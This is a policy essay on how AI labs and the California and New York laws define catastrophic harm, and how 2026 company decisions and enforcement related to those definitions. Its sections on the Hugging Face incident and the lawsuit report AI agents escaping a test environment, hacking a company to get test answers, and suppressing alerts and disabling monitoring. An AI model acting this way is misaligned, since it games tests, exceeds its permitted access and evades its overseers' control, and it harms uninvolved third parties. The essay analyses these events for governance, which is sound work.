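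A simpler explanation is that OpenAI reused thresholds it already had. When OpenAI announced the newer document, it wrote that the document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework's approach. Reusing the thresholds lets the company run one set of tests for both documents, and its staff don't have to remember two definitions of a dangerous model.

If that is what happened, the matching wording shows that OpenAI could adopt a much lower severity definition without changing what it tests for, not that it examined both figures and found that they led to the same thresholds. The casualty figure seems to have had little influence on the thresholds, at least for chemical weapons and cyberattacks. For contagious pathogens, a fresh calculation might well have produced the same threshold.

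### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's weapons thresholds still refer to severity. The threshold for known weapons covers only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", whereas OpenAI's High threshold has no such condition.

Anthropic could define "catastrophic" with a casualty figure. If the threshold were 51 victims, most working nerve agents would qualify, and the company would have to consider help with fairly crude devices. With a threshold of several thousand, it could concentrate on pathogens and on unusually effective ways of dispersing chemicals. The choice would affect which questions its staff put in a test and which requests its filters block. Anthropic has already made a similar choice for novel weapons by comparing the consequences to those of COVID-19.

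Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes numbers, but they measure research rather than harm. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold, and two such years bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic would have to observe or expect roughly that much improvement in a single year.

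OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement can be met if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustainable for several months. Anthropic uses its own baseline, so the two measures aren't directly comparable, but a fivefold acceleration is a later warning than Anthropic's twofold one.

Companies can set these numbers because they can observe their own research, including what their engineers cost and how long it took to improve the last model. They have no similar record of attacks by people using their models to make biological weapons. This is a better reason for leaving casualty figures out of weapons thresholds than any the companies give.

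### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind comes closest to putting a quantity of harm into a threshold. Its critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and a number of victims could replace "at severe scale". The company describes its levels as proportionate to the danger. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company sharpened the critical levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment.

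Google DeepMind tests for these levels with "early warning evaluations". It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. Google DeepMind can base the alert on test results, expert opinion and other information. The framework doesn't explain how any of these would show that the expected harm had become severe.

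The result of a test also depends on the baseline a model is compared with. Google DeepMind uses a baseline with no generative AI, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes a new model look less dangerous, because the models in that baseline could already provide some of the same help. Even if the three companies used the same casualty figure, they could disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

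A company could also use a figure for severe harm after a model reaches the threshold, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI wants its monitoring to catch malicious users before they cause an "unacceptable scale of harm". Google DeepMind considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were. A safeguard that reliably stops a campaign after its first attack might be adequate for a company concerned about thousands of deaths, but inadequate if the first attack could harm 60 people.

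### Calculating expected harm

Other industries often handle such questions by estimating both how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation usually sets criteria for how much risk it will accept, then estimates the likelihood and consequences of harm, and finally compares those estimates with the criteria. The paper mentions two proposals from 2025 that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, one by Wisakanto and colleagues for identifying and analysing AI risks and one by Campos and colleagues for managing them. But it finds that developers and researchers have generally made only limited use of these established methods for frontier AI.

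To see what such a calculation could add, suppose that ten groups with basic scientific training try to make a known chemical weapon each year, and that 1% succeed without a model's help. Half of the successful attacks would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and 2% would kill or seriously injure at least 2,000. Now suppose a new model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%.

The model adds 0.2 successful attacks a year (10 × 0.02). Half of these would exceed California's threshold for the number of people harmed, adding 0.1 catastrophes a year, or one every ten years. OpenAI's minimum would be reached by 0.004 attacks a year, or one every 250 years. If the average successful attack had 100 victims, the model would add an expected 20 victims a year.

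A company could also work backwards from the harm to the capability. Suppose it will accept no more than one additional catastrophe per century, or 0.01 a year. Under California's figure, the model can raise the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 1.2%, and under OpenAI's by at most 5 points, to 6%. The company could then estimate the actual increase by having some volunteers attempt harmless versions of the laboratory work with the model and others without it.

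So in this example the lower casualty figure makes the threshold 25 times stricter. The result depends heavily on the weapon. With a contagious pathogen, if 40% of successful attacks harmed at least 2,000 people, OpenAI's figure would allow an increase to only 1.25%, almost the same as California's. The calculation therefore supports using one threshold for both figures for a contagious disease, but two for a nerve agent.

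The example counts each attack separately, as SB 53 does. OpenAI's framework seems to allow several attacks to count together. This would narrow the gap, because a series of smaller attacks could reach 2,000 victims in total.

### Whether the estimates are too uncertain to use

One objection is that nobody knows the numbers. One group might try to make a weapon each year, or a hundred might, and this alone changes the result by a factor of 100. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, so their past success rate may not predict their future one well. OpenAI tracks only dangers that would be new in some important way, so there are almost certainly few past cases to learn from.

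Methods from older industries don't fully solve this problem. An aircraft manufacturer can test the same part thousands of times, but a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. In its guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. Ziosi and colleagues also see no stable scientific consensus in a field that changes so quickly.

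A precise estimate could even be worse than an adjective such as "meaningful", which at least shows that someone has made a judgement. A company under pressure to release a model could choose low figures for the number of attackers and their success rate, then present the result as science.

The uncertainty remains even if a company leaves out the numbers. If it decides that a model gives "meaningful" help, it has already roughly guessed how much more likely an attack becomes and how bad the attack would be. Experts can dispute those guesses more easily if the company publishes them as ranges instead of only calling the help "meaningful". A chemist could dispute the success rate, for example, and a terrorism researcher could dispute the number of groups.

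Some comparisons also hold despite a great deal of uncertainty. In the example, the threshold based on California's figure is 25 times stricter whether there are ten groups or a thousand, because the number of groups affects both calculations equally. The comparison depends only on the relative frequency of small and large attacks. That is also uncertain, but past attacks and expert knowledge of particular weapons provide some evidence about it. A company could use such a comparison to decide whether a lower severity definition calls for a lower threshold, even if it had no confidence in its estimate of total risk.

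Such estimates are probably too uncertain to be the only basis for a release decision. If the plausible range runs from one expected death a year to a thousand, the calculation can't show that a model is safe. It is still useful for finding which assumptions matter most and for checking whether any reasonable set of them would justify a company's threshold.

OpenAI already does some of this work, but its Frontier Governance Framework doesn't include any of its estimates of severity and probability. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI considered an attack with 60 victims when it decided that Tier 2 should begin with novices.

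## What the law can enforce

SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but not those estimates. California can penalise a company for not publishing a framework, not following it, misleading the public about it or hiding certain incidents. The law sets no penalty for choosing a capability threshold that is too high.

### Where the definition has legal effect

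The enacted text of SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk in six sets of rules.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk in a report on each new model | Large frontier developers | No later than release |
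| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
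| Protect employees who disclose dangers from catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |

Fines apply to fewer companies than the duties do. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing a fine under that clause. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. They depend on the severity of the violation but can't exceed $1 million each, no matter how many people were at risk. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments cut it from $10 million.

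The ban on misleading statements could cause trouble when a company and the law define "catastrophic risk" differently. Suppose a company wrote in its voluntary policy that the catastrophic risk from a model was very low, while knowing of a substantial chance that the model would help someone carry out a nerve-agent attack with 60 victims. If the policy used the term for threats to humanity's existence, the statement might be true by the company's definition but false by the law's. A court would probably consider how readers would understand the statement, and a clear note about the definition, like Anthropic's footnote, would help the company. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

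Employees can enforce the whistleblower rules themselves in court. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. But the rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must also reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee worried about an attack with 30 victims would not meet the test for danger, though California's general whistleblower law might still protect a report that the company had broken another law.

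### No ban on releasing a dangerous model

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but it doesn't forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A developer could publish an assessment showing a serious risk to thousands of people and release the model the same day. This would violate SB 53 only if the developer's own framework ruled out the release.

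New York's original RAISE Act contained a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act doesn't appear to have one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists its main requirements as safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures. New York also requires large developers to submit a filing before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The filing must identify the company and, if it is privately held, its owners, but it doesn't have to show that the model is safe.

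### New York's different machinery

The amended RAISE Act copies California's severity definition but gives New York more administrative power than California's law gives that state. Pozza, Scott and White describe a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In California, the Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only about which federal rules may replace the state's incident reporting. If the New York office can make rules about the act's undefined terms, it could explain what "single incident" or "serious injury" means, and companies might follow its reading in all three states.

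New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but New York's report can be due later because the two periods start at different points. California's 15 days start when the incident is discovered. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. A company that noticed a model deceiving its staff and spent three weeks deciding whether this was a critical safety incident might miss California's deadline before New York's 72 hours had started.

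Both the new office and the state's attorney general can enforce parts of the act against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. When Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office gave the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue under the act, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The final version leaves out the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Large developers share the cost of administering their disclosures.

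The laws also apply to different developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the RAISE Act exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has neither limit, so it may apply to developers based outside California.

### A company's own promises

The strongest duty in SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes. To prove a violation, the attorney general must show that the framework required something and the company didn't do it. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the model posed a catastrophic risk. A precise promise, such as completing a certain test before every release, is therefore much easier to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

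A company can change a promise that has become inconvenient. The law requires it to publish a material change within 30 days, but not before acting on it. A company might therefore change a rule, release a model under the new one, and explain the change weeks later. The statute doesn't specify which version applies in the meantime.

The duty plainly covers OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company presents as its framework under SB 53. That document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI governs deployment, and it's less clear whether the duty covers that framework too.

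The state can reasonably argue that SB 53 applies to the Preparedness Framework. The law defines a framework by its function, not its title, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition. Among other things, a framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If a compliance document covers that topic by pointing to another document, the state can argue that the other document contains a required part of the framework. The legislature also instructed courts to interpret the act liberally.

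OpenAI could answer that the law requires "a" framework and leaves the company to write it, so the company can decide which document counts as its framework. Its compliance document contains a separate promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, so it may cover deployment even without the Preparedness Framework. In contract law, by comparison, California courts treat a separate document as part of a contract only if the reference to it is clear and unequivocal, and pointing readers to more information may not be enough.

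No court appears to have decided how much of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is legally binding. A court might well accept that OpenAI must follow the deployment procedures its compliance document relies on, without making the whole framework binding. The promise to halt development at a Critical threshold could then remain voluntary, because it does not concern deployment.

The state could also use the ban on misleading statements. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. If the company had secretly stopped using it, that description would probably be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, even if a different document was its legal framework. A single broken promise is harder to challenge this way, because the company may have meant to keep it.

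### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's complaint about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex concerned this duty to follow a framework. According to Fortune, OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording, but the group argued that the company should have clarified it before releasing the model.

The act has no rule on how to read an ambiguous framework. Vague drafting would protect companies if courts gave them the benefit of the doubt. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar approach here would favour the state. The good-faith exemption wouldn't clearly help OpenAI either, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework.

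Fortune reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on the severity and duration of the violation. The statute caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove several violations to reach that total. The statute doesn't mention duration, so a long breach would lead to a penalty above $1 million only if a court divided it into separate violations.

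The complaint led to no finding or penalty from the state, so it did not settle what the duty means. But it showed that outsiders can compare a company's published promises with its conduct.

### Hugging Face and the four kinds of incident

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models left a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack imposed costs on an uninvolved company, but no one has reported any deaths or injuries. Days after the breach, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data.

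The incident met the conduct part of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. But the harm fell short of the law's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so in this case, unusually, the thresholds determined whether the incident qualified.

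Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same is true of unauthorised access to a model's weights. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing suggests that the losses came near the $1 billion it requires. Deception of the developer was therefore the only kind that could plausibly apply.

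In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI explain that an incident falls into the deception category only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. They think the agents may have done this by cheating on OpenAI's test, but the agents may instead have used every available way to solve the task without trying to hide it.

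The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion applies only to the deception category and only to tests meant to provoke deception, so it is narrower than KQED's report that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack and didn't design the test to produce an attack on a real company.

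Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy, because the limited financial harm fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. That is a fair reading, but the text refers to an increase in risk, not to the harm done. Hundreds of agents attacking a company on their own initiative could be evidence that a much more destructive attack had become more likely. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before much of the detail was public, and concluded only that it was unclear how the law applied.

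Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. In his office's view, then, OpenAI had no duty to file a report. His statement leaves open whether the company told the state anything voluntarily, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details of the attack public instead.

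Arnold and Llerena point out that the rule is circular. Officials often need information to judge whether a model was deceptive or whether the danger has grown, but a company has to report only if the answer is already yes. They recommend lighter reporting for a wider range of events, including model theft and loss of control that hurt nobody, and keeping the present narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

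California considered wider categories of incident, but amendments restricted some of them to incidents that caused actual harm, according to the Assembly committee. New York's original act was also broader. A spokesman for its sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that it could cover "events that haven't yet led to harm" if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face incident would have been more likely to qualify under that wording, but New York adopted California's categories before its own law took effect.

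In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The article reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did, and that none of these events triggered the law. California does not appear to have amended the reporting rules since.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had subpoenaed OpenAI. Bonta sued on November 16.

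On its front page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Neither law requires 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or comfort, and the unfair-competition law covers deceptive business practices. The unfair-competition law also lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so citing it doesn't rule out an argument based on SB 53. SB 53's duties add to existing law and don't limit other remedies.

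Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, when it had failed to follow its own internal policies. If the state proves this, a voluntary promise could have legal consequences as a deceptive statement, even if SB 53 doesn't make it binding. The complaint also alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has yet to test these allegations.

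*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. A court order could restrict how OpenAI develops models, which SB 53's fines can't do directly. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

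Boone also describes OpenAI's later disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This seems closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack does. To qualify, it would still have to involve deceptive techniques and demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### Who checks

The lawsuit bears on a criticism that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a year earlier. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the group argued that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 requires no independent audit or government inspection. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to let them verify its claims.

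The rules on internal use leave much to the company. A large developer must send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, but if its framework calls for few assessments, it has little to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum standards, such a rule gives companies an incentive to assess less. They also object that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use. SB 53 expressly lets officials send incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but the provision doesn't list the internal-use summaries.

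In the findings at the start of the act, the legislature explained that it wanted to give officials and the public timely information about the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It expected transparency to improve accountability, but acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. The law's defenders can add that it gives companies reasons to be honest even without inspections. An insider can expose a false statement, the attorney general can sue over it, and a company that removes sensitive material from a published document must keep the full version for five years.

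The events of 2026 support both sides in part. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI publishes its framework and reports on its models, which is how a transparency law is meant to work. But publication failed in the Hugging Face case because the important facts were inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, even the attorney general's subpoenas produced mostly public information, company blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, mandatory summaries would have been a poor substitute for someone with access to the company's systems. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which addresses the criticism more directly than anything in California's law.

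### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override these state laws, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft bill that would block certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the blocked laws as those on AI development, which would presumably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

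A Senate draft reported in September would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would override state AI laws, but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December, so SB 53 remains in force and the laws of New York and Illinois are still due to take effect in January.

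In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court to strike down SB 53 or Congress to override it.

The two congressional drafts would affect the severity definition very differently. A three-year pause without a federal replacement would leave large developers with no American statute requiring them to consider an attack with 51 victims. California's lawsuit might survive, since nuisance and unfair-competition laws apply to every kind of business. But OpenAI could argue that the state was using those laws to regulate AI development. Under the Senate's approach, Congress or a federal agency would have to decide what makes a model unsafe enough to block. If it borrowed California's figures, a definition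 that now mainly governs disclosure could determine whether a company may release a model.

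## What company decisions have rested on

For now, companies decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained several decisions to release, restrict or pause their most capable systems. They often cited their voluntary frameworks, and OpenAI also cited incidents in which its own models had escaped a test environment or gained access to the internet. The explanations rarely mention the figures for deaths or damage that laws and the companies' frameworks use to define severe harm.

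### The designation of Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused some internal work, restricted Astra's network access, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required.

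OpenAI confirmed the designation on September 1, after testing Astra on attacks against real software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts supervised the attacks but could not give the model any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

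OpenAI designated Astra even though some of the evidence was weaker. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "hardened" systems, so a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have relied on that result.

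On the same day, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. This conclusion depends on its definition of severe harm, but OpenAI didn't repeat the figures in that definition or estimate the remaining risk. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. These results suggest that harm had become less likely, but they don't show how large a disaster OpenAI had in mind.

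OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and accepted that its safety checks would sometimes block legitimate security work.

OpenAI's promise in its framework to halt development at the Critical level was never fully tested. The company designated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so it never had a model that it had formally designated Critical but still considered inadequately protected. The August precautions served much the same purpose as a halt, but some Astra training and evaluation continued under them.

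In biology, the numbers OpenAI uses are test scores. One test has 322 questions on virology laboratory problems, and OpenAI set the mark for concern at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored about 56%. It passed the mark on three of four such tests when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and the company treated it as High as a precaution. Astra did not reach the mark on any of the four tests for the Critical level. For three of those tests, OpenAI said it was difficult to set a mark and consulted 14 outside experts. The marks are based on a model's skill, so they would be the same if the definition of severe harm began at 51 victims.

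### Two pauses after incidents

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

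The Preparedness Framework didn't clearly require this pause. It requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had rated its previous models High, and Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI cited the early evidence about Astra as a second reason for slowing down, but it also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework.

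OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause, it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model had reached a capability threshold.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that under the safeguards OpenAI described on November 18, models are trained without internet access and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35-second limit applies to every covered job, regardless of how many people a failure might hurt.

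Neither incident had close to 51 victims, let alone thousands, and California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack didn't require a report. Yet OpenAI has stopped more training in response to these incidents than in response to any estimate of severe harm. A loss of control was reason enough to stop because it showed that the company's containment had failed.

### Anthropic's judgements

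On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in those fields must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that Mythos had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests behind such judgments would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

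This threshold includes the comparison with COVID-19, so the decision based on it has the closest link of all these decisions to a quantity of harm. But the threshold also requires that the model be able to replace a world-leading specialist. If Anthropic's staff conclude that it can't, they don't have to estimate how many people the weapon would kill.

The restrictions on cyber capabilities are harder to trace to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's compliance framework does cover cyberattacks, so the law may have played a part, but it is just as plausible that Anthropic didn't want its model to cause a hacking scandal.

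Anthropic's judgement on automated research changed during the year. In February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold in the policy then in force. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

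On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met its current threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's threshold measures the speed of research rather than the number of victims or the amount of damage.

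Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30 that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

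The training delay came 20 days after Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, but the timing alone doesn't show that the threshold caused the delay. The Responsible Scaling Policy commits Anthropic to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals. In April, Anthropic had clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. The training delay could have been a pause of this kind, which Anthropic could have ordered without any policy.

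### Google DeepMind's model reports

In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but had reached the alert threshold for the lower cyber level. The company responded with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

Senior staff have to approve the response to an alert. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan.

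| Decision | Basis the company gave | Figure for deaths or damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work, August 7 | Preparedness Framework | None |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, announced August 18 | Hugging Face incident, and the Preparedness Framework for Astra | None |
| OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, September 1, and releases it, September 3 | Preparedness Framework | None in the designation; "multibillion-dollar" in one scenario in the system card |
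| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | A model gained internet access | None reported |
| OpenAI sets out its safeguards, November 18 | Risks at each stage from research to release | None reported |
| Anthropic finds Opus 4.6 below a research threshold, February | Responsible Scaling Policy | None |
| Anthropic finds Mythos 5.2 below the novel-weapons threshold, November | Responsible Scaling Policy | No number, but the threshold refers to COVID-19 |
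| Anthropic says it has met its research threshold, November 10 | Responsible Scaling Policy | None in the threshold |
| Anthropic delays training, November 30 | Security and alignment | None reported |
| Google DeepMind reports a cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework | None in the threshold |

### The legal definition in system cards

In its system card for Astra, OpenAI measures the model against its own Preparedness Framework. Neither the capability assessment nor the description of threats uses SB 53's definition of severe harm, although the law allows a company to publish its required report on a new model as part of a system card.

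One OpenAI passage on cybersecurity comes close to the law's scale. It lists three "catastrophic-risk scenarios": an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems "with multibillion-dollar consequences". A loss of a few billion dollars would exceed California's $1 billion threshold but fall far short of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The passage also uses the statutory term, "catastrophic risk", whereas the Preparedness Framework has used "severe harm" since 2025.

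The passage is better evidence for OpenAI's claim that its safeguards also cover harms below its own severity threshold than for the idea that OpenAI took this scenario from the statute. The company already used "catastrophic risk" in 2023, before the law existed, and "consequences" needn't mean damage to property. OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with such an intrusion in mind, but didn't make release depend on a sum of money.

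Anthropic covers the statutory thresholds in its compliance documents, so it doesn't have to apply them in a Risk Report written under its voluntary policy. Companies may use the legal definition more in the summaries of internal risks that they send to California, but they don't have to publish those summaries.

### Three explanations for the same decisions

The Astra designation is the best evidence that voluntary frameworks govern what companies do in practice. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold in its current form in April 2025, when it was still "theoretical", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). Sixteen months later, OpenAI followed the rule at some disadvantage to itself, even though an outside result gave it grounds to argue against doing so. If the framework were only for show, OpenAI could have waited for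 firmer evidence before restricting its own staff.

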